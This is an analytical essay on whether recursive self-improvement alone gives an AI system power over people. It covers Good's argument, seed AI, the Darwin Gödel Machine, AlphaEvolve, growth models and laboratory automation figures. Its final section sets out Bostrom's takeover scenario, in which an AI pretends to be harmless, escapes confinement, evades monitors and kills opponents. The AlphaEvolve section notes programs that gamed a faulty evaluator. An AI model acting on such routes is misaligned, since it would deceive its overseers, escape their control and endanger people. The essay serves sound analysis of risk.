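# Whether recursive self-improvement alone gives an AI system power over people

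## Self-improvement and power over people: what is being asked

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved version then does the same. The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s, and as of late 2026 several of the largest AI companies treat it as a goal, a danger or both. Much of the worry about it is that a system that keeps improving might end up deciding what happens to people. But becoming more capable is different from gaining power over people, so the claim that one leads to the other needs an argument.

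Suppose a programmer rents a server and leaves a program running on it overnight. The program fixes faults in other software and is also allowed to rewrite its own code. At midnight it can fix 30 of the 100 faults in a test set, and at seven in the morning it can fix 60. Its skill has doubled on this measure, but almost nothing else has changed. The hosting company still owns the machine, and the programmer still pays the rent and can stop paying. The program has the same passwords as before and is allowed to read the same folders. It has no money, and nobody takes orders from it.

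This situation could change within hours in two ways. The faults that the program can now find may include one in the software that keeps it inside its folders, and it could then do things it isn't permitted to do. Or the programmer may like the results and give the program access to an entire company's code. The program would break out of its folders by its own action, helped by a flaw in the software, whereas a person would grant it access to the company's code. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement and power is about how far a system could get by breaking through restrictions, and how much people would simply give it.

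### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a paragraph for it. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
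2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step claims more than it may seem to. If people managed to build the machine, and the machine is a much better designer than people are, then it should be able to improve on its own design. This supports one round of improvement, but an explosion needs each round to produce enough improvement for another, which the definition does not guarantee. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made a related point in 2007. Suppose that human intelligence can, given enough time, create an artificial mind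 that equals it. That mind could presumably create its own equal too, but it does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit.

The first four steps of Good's argument describe only a machine that gets better at thinking. Nobody obeys anybody in them. Control, which matters for the question of power, appears only in the last clause, as a proviso that Good did not derive from the earlier steps.

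A defender could answer that "all intellectual activities" must include those of generals, salesmen and burglars, so step 1 already includes the means to power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later built an argument about AI takeover on a similar idea. But this reading makes step 1 a much larger claim, because a self-improvement loop that made a machine superb only at software engineering would not have produced an ultraintelligent machine.

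Good started from a machine that was already more intelligent than any person. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked how a much weaker system might reach that level. He used the name "seed AI" for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. His analysis separates the improver from what it improves. Human culture, for instance, grows faster as it accumulates, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains doing the work stay about the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, each round of gains makes the improver itself more intelligent for the next.

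He did not expect this to happen all at once. At the lowest stage the AI can only tidy code, much as an optimizing compiler makes a program run faster when translating it into machine instructions. Later it improves a few of its own components, though it contributes far less than the programmers do. Later still it does a significant share of the work while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity, and after that its improvements are of the same kind as theirs but not as good. On this account, recursive self-improvement follows once a system has a fair amount of intelligence, and it is "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

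Yudkowsky's list of a machine mind's possible advantages includes the ability to absorb new hardware, which bears directly on power. Such a mind could gain perhaps hundreds of times as much computing power as it had. In his example, the project shows an important result, receives new funding, and buys or rents a bigger system. So even in one of the founding texts, a large increase in resources depends on people deciding to pay for it.

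Later usage has narrowed the term. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these ideas developed, uses it only for a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This definition leaves out the programmers who dominate the early stages in the 2002 paper.

### Three processes with one name

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has changed in a similar way, except that it has become looser as well as stricter. The term now refers to at least three different processes.

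Self-modification, in which a program edits its own code, need not lead to sustained improvement. A system with a fixed set of routines for speeding up code can apply them to itself, but it stops improving once it has used up the opportunities those routines can detect. The program on the rented server may be such a system. It went from 30 to 60 overnight, and it may still be at 60 next month. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyses the limits that computation itself places on the process.

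AI can also help people build the next model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Indian newspaper Mint in September 2026 that developers had for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a more advanced form, in which AI agents (models that carry out many steps of a task by themselves) complete research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Some researchers want to stay at this stage. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that having human researchers and AI systems improve AI together is a more achievable and better goal than self-improvement.

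In the strict sense of recursive self-improvement, AI builds its successor without people. Anthropic's mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses this sense, describing an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company adds that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

The laboratories do not agree on which of these to call recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Mint, some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only fully autonomous work. Fortune (2026) takes a position between these, applying the term to models that design and build the next generation "with little human intervention". OpenAI writes of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, in a passage that the article *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes, while Anthropic writes that RSI has not arrived. Because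 definitions vary, the two companies need not disagree about any fact. OpenAI calls the most autonomous form "full RSI" and says that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

While people take part in the research, each round of self-improvement depends on someone who can refuse to run it. Full automation removes that chance to refuse. A company can still own a laboratory where no human does research, just as it can own a warehouse with no staff, and it can still cut the electricity. But its employees may no longer understand how the newest model works or notice when something is wrong with it. Full automation could cause this real loss of control without a hostile act by anyone, but that doesn't mean the model has gained control.

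Two researchers at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, also treat self-improvement and power over people as separate subjects. In a research note (METR, 2026), they explain that they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to forecast capabilities. How capable AI systems become is one input to the assessment of risk, and it has to be combined with others.

### Power to do things and power over people

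The word "power" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined it as the production of intended effects. In that sense, a better chess program has more power than a worse one, and the program on the server gained power overnight. Philosophers call this "power to". It is close to what people in AI mean by capability, which is what a system can do on a task when it has the access and resources the task requires.

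"Power over" is a relation between parties. The best-known definition comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* was published in the early 1920s, after his death. He defined power as the chance, within a social relationship, of carrying out one's own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. This definition allows for power that rests on intelligence, as well as on money or soldiers. But it requires a relationship, and a will that can prevail over someone who objects. A program that becomes able to solve twice as many problems but has no contact with people meets neither requirement.

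Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, wanted something that he could measure. In *The Concept of Power* (1957) he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

power of A over B = (probability that B does x if A acts) − (probability that B does x if A does not act)

Suppose the programmer would renew the server's lease with probability 0.5 if left alone, and 0.8 after reading a report from the program that recommends renewal. The program then has a power of 0.3 over that decision, though it may have none over any other. If the programmer stops reading its reports, the program's power over the lease falls to zero, even if its skill doubles.

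Dahl gives the example of a man on a street corner who commands all the cars to drive on the right. He has no power over the drivers, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman at a junction who orders the traffic to turn off does have power, since the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. He need not be cleverer than they are, because they habitually obey his uniform and office. Dahl called such resources the base of power and stressed that a base is inert until somebody uses it. He was willing to count personal charm as part of a president's base, so intelligence can surely be part of one too. How much power it yields then depends on the means of using it and on the people it is used to influence.

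Neither definition was written with machines in mind, and each leaves a gap. Weber's requires a will, and people dispute whether an AI system has anything like one. Dahl's, taken literally, gives a snowstorm power over drivers because it gets them to do what they otherwise would not, so an AI system should count only if its behaviour is at least aimed at a result. Dahl's definition also leaves out someone who decides what happens to people without getting them to do anything, for example by poisoning a well. A definition of power over people that works for AI therefore has to cover both the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not and the ability to decide what happens to them despite their resistance.

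In *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith identified three instruments of power. Condign power works by threat or punishment, compensatory power by payment or other reward, and conditioned power by persuasion, education and habit, so that people may submit without noticing. He traced these instruments to three sources: personality, property and organization. Intelligence would come under personality, but payment requires property, and a threat requires some means of carrying it out, which in modern societies is usually an organization. A system that improves itself does not thereby gain property or people working for it, although it may be better placed to acquire both.

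Two further routes to power, authority and dependence, rest largely on what the weaker party accepts or needs. Weber had a narrower term for authority, *Herrschaft*, the chance that particular people will obey a command. People often obey a command because of the position it comes from, without weighing its content, and other people confer that position. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A, which grows with how much B wants what A supplies and shrinks when B can get it elsewhere. A hospital that can no longer schedule its operations without a certain program is in a weak position relative to whoever controls that program, even if nobody has made a threat.

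### What "alone" can mean

Whether self-improvement alone gives a system power over people depends on how one reads "alone".

"This system has improved itself" does not logically imply "this system has power over people". In the rented-server example, one can describe everything the program does that night, without contradiction, and nobody in the description obeys it. The usual way to resist this answer is to define the end product as something that has power. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, does this in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* He says a superintelligence would by definition be in a position to outfox us, and compares us to his dog, which does not want him to leave the house alone but has not worked out how to stop him. He adds that sceptics will reply that when a problem exists "by definition", the premises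 may be assuming the conclusion. The sceptics have a point, because if "superintelligence" means something that wins every contest with human beings, we cannot settle by definition whether self-improvement would produce one.

Taken causally, the question is whether self-improvement tends to bring about power through steps that the system can take unaided. Every AI system runs on chips and electricity that people supply, so "unaided" must allow for some background conditions, just as people say that a match lit a fire even though the match needed oxygen. The parties disagree about which conditions count as background. If the program starts with an internet connection, a payment card and ten thousand users, it seems to need few further steps to gain influence. If it starts on a disconnected machine, it seems to need many, or to have no way to gain influence at all. A fair test is to hold fixed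 the access, money and permissions that the system had before it improved, and then consider what more it could get through its added ability if nobody chose, for reasons of their own, to give it more. Even then, if the program tricks an employee into revealing a password, that is the program's own step, whereas if the employee hands over the password to save time, it is not, and many real cases would fall somewhere between.

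The nearest thing to a direct answer from a laboratory concerns this causal reading. Anthropic writes that achieving recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change" in industrial production, the organization of societies or the working of markets. More intelligence cannot hold an election sooner than a constitution allows, or learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting for the decades. Yet the same essay grants that a world of fast self-improvement could become dominated by the self-improving model, as its capabilities eclipse those of humans and it proliferates across the economy. The two passages are compatible. One is about speed and the other about where things may end up, and the second depends on more than the loop, because a model does not normally spread through an economy unless a great many people install it. (It could also spread by copying itself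 without leave, which is a question about computer security.)

A historical version of the question is whether recursive self-improvement alone has already given any AI system power over people. If Anthropic is right that no system can yet develop its successor autonomously, this cannot have happened in the strict sense of the term. The lack of cases is weak evidence about the future, because there has been no strict self-improvement to observe. In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, and the task is to find power that came from the improvement itself rather than from the customers, budgets and access that accompanied it.

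These readings can have different answers, such as "no", "quite possibly" and "not yet", without contradiction. Arguments on the subject tend to go wrong by switching from one reading to another. One side shows that ability is not the same as power and concludes that there is nothing to fear. The other shows that a sufficiently able system could take power, then writes as though gaining that ability were the same as taking power.

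The causal reading raises most of the questions worth arguing about, and it has several steps. First, the self-improvement loop has to produce something more general than skill at the tasks used to measure it, while other parties control the chips, money and permissions. Second, higher intelligence has to bring the abilities that matter in dealing with people. Third, the system has to use those abilities to gain power, which even a very capable system might have no tendency to do. Finally, it needs a means: control of computers, persuasion or deception, payment, threats, or the authority and dependence that people create when they hand over decisions. These means are alternatives, so blocking one leaves the others available. The first three steps are all necessary, so if self-improvement doesn't supply one of them, something else has to.

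## What a self-improving system gains, and what stays in other hands

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that rewrites its own code to get better at programming. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail to follow each round of the self-improvement loop and see which parts the program could change and which parts stayed under people's control.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. In practice nobody can prove this about a system built on a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

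What improves is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it. That code settles which tools the model can use, what information it gets and how often it may try. The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
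2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more. If it then ranks among the best two and has solved over 40%, it attempts a further 140.
5. The program keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, and discards the rest. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because a later improvement may build on one of them.

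After 80 turns, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These numbers come from changes that a good programmer might make to their own tools. The agent became able to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace a few words without overwriting the rest. It also began attempting a task several times and having a language model choose the best attempt.

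To test whether the feedback mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the starting agent made every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. This version's gains levelled off early. The full system was therefore improving itself to some extent, as well as searching through many possible designs.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. Anthropic had trained it, and the researchers paid to use it. Zhang and colleagues would like a future version to retrain its own model, but they left this out because training takes so much computing power. The program also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Other people had written the test tasks. The researchers set the time limits, restricted the agents' access to networks and ran everything in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. A run on SWE-bench took about two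 weeks and cost about $22,000, with funding from research institutes, public grants and donors. If the researchers had stopped paying Anthropic, the loop would have stopped, however good the latest agent was.

When the researchers put a newer Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks. The starting agent solved only 19.0% with the same model. The self-written code therefore made a large difference, even with a model the loop had never used. But the program could not have produced the newer model itself and depended on Anthropic to train it.

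### Stronger loops since 2025

A higher score on programming tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent is better at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the current best agent may not produce the strongest descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore uses a measure based on whole lines of descent. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent can also rewrite the procedure that generates later agents, so that procedure can improve too.

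Scores have risen a good deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites 56.7% for one later system and 78.3% for another on a 60-task set from SWE-bench. But these systems used different language models, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from better loops and how much from better models.

Self-improving systems still depend on outside suppliers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets agents and their graders evolve together, which moves part of the testing inside the loop. But its main experiments ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, within a total budget the researchers set. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run of a comparable system on SWE-bench costs about $13,000, with testing as the main expense.

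Late in 2026 some researchers began letting models alter their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment by researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities, on an open model with 27 billion weights. The model received its own weights, some graded practice problems in mathematics and a place to run code, with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

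A system called A-Evolve-Training completed four rounds of adjusting how a language model trains, slightly improving the model's test results. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubted that such experiments offer a convincing path to full recursive self-improvement. Programs that get better through feedback have existed for decades, he noted. It is much harder to build one that does its own research, develops its own hardware and tests the results in the real world.

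### AlphaEvolve and the value of one per cent

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop of this kind that Google has put to practical use. The company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs go into the next round.

AlphaEvolve discovered a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another of its discoveries sped up by 23% a calculation that Gemini relies on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped to speed up the training of its own underlying model.

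AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If every later round also saved 1%, Google would need 69 rounds to halve the training time, though even the first saving is welcome to a company that spends billions on computing. But Google owns the machines that AlphaEvolve frees, about 0.7% of its computing capacity, and decides how to use them and the time saved.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, calls the system a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had previously taken people months.

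People still have to tell a self-improving system what counts as better. The user typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of the programs it produced raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of answer that the evaluator scored wrongly. A system that optimizes a score will also find mistakes in how the score is calculated, and if nobody notices them, the score rises without any gain in ability.

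### When each round comes faster

Whether small gains add up to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the next gain becomes harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approach this with a growth model from the economist Charles Jones. A simple version is

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of the software, R is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant. The left side is the speed at which A rises. A doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half as much computing. By one measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

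The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate; below 1, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to improve the software by a given percentage as the software gets better. The larger β is, the sooner good ideas run out.

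If β = 1 and the number of human researchers is fixed, A rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. To keep A growing by a steady percentage, a company has to keep adding researchers.

Now let AI do the research. Suppose that software twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so that R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives, with a new constant c,

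dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of c · A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller, the rate falls even though AI does all the work.

Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, and keep β = 1:

| Doubling | Time it takes at λ = 1.2 | Time it takes at λ = 0.8 |
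|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |

At λ = 1.2 each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then 1/(1 − 0.87), about 7.7 times the first doubling time, so all of them would fit into less than eight years. At λ = 0.8 each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total has no limit. (It may seem odd that doubling the researchers should more than double the progress. But only the difference between λ and β matters here, and λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 gives the same times as the middle column.)

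Even in the explosive case, the work gets harder. At λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 1.74 times as much research as the last, but the AI does research twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each further improvement takes more work.

No real software keeps doubling forever. If a calculation already uses half of what a chip can deliver, rewriting it can make it at most twice as fast. There is also no reason to expect λ and β to stay the same for eight years. The model is an illustration of how two laboratories could both hand all their research to AI, and one could speed up while the other slowed down.

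If growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the boundary between the two cases. They don't claim much precision for this. The estimates of software progress they cite include 2.5-fold a year for one stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, these would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1.

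### Do scarce chips stop the loop?

The worked example assumed that better software brings proportionally more research. But AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and 10% into the final training of models.

If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, going from a thousand AI researchers to a million will give it far more ideas to test but no more experiments. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, the extra thinking adds almost nothing, and software can't improve much faster than the supply of chips allows.

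The reply is that the proportions aren't fixed. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, stop a hopeless one after an hour, or learn from a small model what others would learn from a large one. More efficient software also reduces the computation some experiments need. On this view, a million researchers would get much more out of the same 100 slots, though surely not a thousand times more.

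The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing from changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, also from 2025, supports the bottleneck view, suggesting that improvements to training have helped mainly in very large models. If so, a self-improving system limited to a fixed set of chips might discover methods that it couldn't benefit from until it had more chips.

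*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) made an earlier and more general argument that a system's surroundings limit its improvement. It starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises with intelligence, growth is eventually only linear. In the model above, this is like λ being 1 less than β.

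To see whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall considered prediction, an ability on which hacking and social manipulation partly depend. A system can predict better in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions. But he defined these as whatever the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
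- It can get better data, which it has to collect from the world.

To keep improving, a system mainly needs faster hardware and better data, and editing code provides neither. If both become harder to find or more expensive, the intelligence explosion slows and then stops.

Benthall grants that this isn't decisive. A ceiling only matters to a system that is close to it, and a 700-fold gain in efficiency within seven years suggests that AI software had a lot of room to improve. His point about data has held up better, though people dispute it too. Some researchers believe that most advances in AI software let systems learn more from the same amount of data. Others, such as Beren Millidge, argue that most of those advances consist of better data.

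Money can help overcome a shortage of chips. Better AI earns more, the income buys more chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and think it already operates within individual companies. It could sustain an acceleration that would stall with software improvements alone. But each cycle still requires customers to pay, managers to order chips and a factory to make them.

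### How far the laboratories have got

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

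In that test, people set the goal and the checks in advance. Anthropic still considers Claude much worse than its staff at choosing goals. To measure models' judgement, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how each session had ended then judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model from April 2026. This is progress, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

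*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a broader figure that the company announced in September 2026. Anthropic says the share Claude leads was under 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its name for agents that do a few days' research under human direction.

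These are the companies' own numbers. The nearest thing to an outside check is a study METR published in November 2026, based on confidential data and interviews at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation.

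There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. METR's index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, arguing that it would help others go faster. METR found that staff use AI mainly as an assistant, and that it can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the next year.

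Giving every researcher a better AI tool can double a laboratory's speed once without creating a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise warn that more participation by AI doesn't on its own establish a sustained loop of improvement. The loop continues only if the better AI contributes enough to research to produce the next gain, with no increase in staff or chips.

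Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues estimate how much a gain in AI ability must raise research effort to sustain the self-improvement loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. When software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, the score rises by roughly 6.5 points. Those points must then raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

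They then compare this with experience. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain, and the authors think even fourfold is very likely too high.

So the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet. But Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR's later finding is consistent with this. AI's contribution is now large enough to measure from outside, and the threshold may not be far away.

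### Who controls the inputs

Even if the loop sustained itself, it might produce uneven abilities, because it only requires AI to get better at improving AI software. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely than acceleration across all tasks. The gains could extend to other tasks, for instance if the system discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples. But getting very good at speeding up training code does not by itself teach a system to negotiate with its electricity supplier.

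However good it becomes, the loop also continues to need things that other parties control:

- Chips: a small number of companies design and manufacture them, and cloud companies and AI laboratories own most of the large collections. Better software can get more work out of each chip and help to design the next one. It can't make one without a factory.
- Electricity: utilities and grid operators supply it, and local opposition can keep a data centre from being built at all. Developers cancelled at least 20 such projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.
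- Money: it comes from customers and, for the laboratories, largely from investors who expect later profits. Company managers decide how much of it goes into the next round.
- Data: publishers, users and specialist firms control much of what a laboratory needs. An AI system can produce its own exercises in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, but somebody or something has to go out and measure new facts about the world.
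- Permission to run: the laboratory's managers decide whether a training run starts and whether it continues, as OpenAI's managers did when they paused training in 2026, and governments can restrict what the managers may do.

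## The argument that higher intelligence brings every other kind of power

People control the chips, money and permission that an AI system needs to run, but a sufficiently intelligent system might steal, earn or buy them, or persuade their owners to give them up. Human control would then last only until the system became intelligent enough. The best-known argument for this view, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is also the strongest case that self-improvement alone could lead to power over people.

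### Six superpowers

Bostrom starts from the success of our own species. Human mental faculties are only slightly better than those of other animals, he argues, yet that small difference was enough to make us dominant, so a much larger difference could bring extreme power. He then picks out six skills that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

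- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and escaping human control.
- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- Technology research: creating weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning the money to pay for everything else.

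Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the system substantially outdoes the rest of civilization combined. A program that hacks better than any living person doesn't qualify unless it can also beat all the world's security engineers working together. It is hard to deny that a system with all six superpowers, so defined, could get power over people, but Bostrom still has to show that a self-improving system would acquire them.

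He answers that a system good enough at intelligence amplification, the first superpower, has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach", because it can build whatever mental skill it lacks. For example, a system that is superb at AI research but hopeless at negotiation could design a version of itself that negotiates well. This is a serious reply to the worry that a self-improvement loop would produce only a very good programmer.

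But to build a better negotiator, the system needs some way to tell good negotiating from bad. It can read records of past negotiations and practise against copies of itself, which may improve its negotiating a great deal. To learn what a particular minister will accept, it has to deal with the minister, or with people who know her.

Indirect reach also covers only abilities, so a system can develop a trader's skill without getting a trader's account. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, sets out the superpower claim as a separate premise, that the system would have both the "cognitive and physical means" to control every resource on Earth. Intelligence amplification might supply the cognitive means, but the physical means need a further argument. Bostrom tries to provide one with his takeover scenario, which describes how a system might get them.

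### The takeover scenario

The scenario has four phases. In the first, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a seed AI that helps more and more with its own development. It still depends on them for nearly everything, including the decision to continue.

The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes the main force behind its own progress. An intelligence explosion follows, and by the end the AI is strongly superintelligent and may have all the superpowers it lacked before. This assumes that the available chips can support the whole explosion and that nobody stops it. Whether the chips are sufficient depends on the growth model's two exponents and on how much progress clever researchers can make without more experiments. A manager's single approval can cover an explosion that takes a weekend, but if it takes three years, managers have to renew their approval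 many times, with new results to consider each time.

In the next stage, covert preparation, the AI works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be harmless, and escapes from confinement if it has to. This stage depends on secrecy. Self-improvement may make a system better at deceiving people, but it doesn't take away their logs or stop them from using other AI systems as monitors. If the system also starts to scheme a month before it can hide its scheming, it leaves evidence from that month.

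An AI system needs access as well as intelligence to gain power over people. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes a scenario in which researchers test a seed AI in a sandbox, are reassured by its good behaviour, and let it out. The AI may have behaved well to get released, in which case its cunning partly explains the release. But Bostrom also describes pressures on the researchers that don't come from the AI's self-improvement. Smarter machines have caused fewer accidents for years, large industries have money at stake, people who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong, and everyone involved is excited.

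In the last phase, overt implementation, the AI no longer needs to hide and carries out its plan, perhaps starting by killing the people who could oppose it. By then it must have factories, weapons or some other physical means. Building or capturing them takes time, and the AI has to do it during the covert phase without anyone working out what they are for.

Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether anyone gets one depends on how long the intelligence explosion takes compared with the gap between rivals. Suppose two projects are six months apart. If it takes a week to go from human-level ability to superintelligence, the first project finishes its explosion before the second has started its own. If it takes three years, the second project's system stays only six months behind, and its owners can use it to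 detect and resist the first. Every month the leading system spends in hiding also gives its rivals time to catch up.

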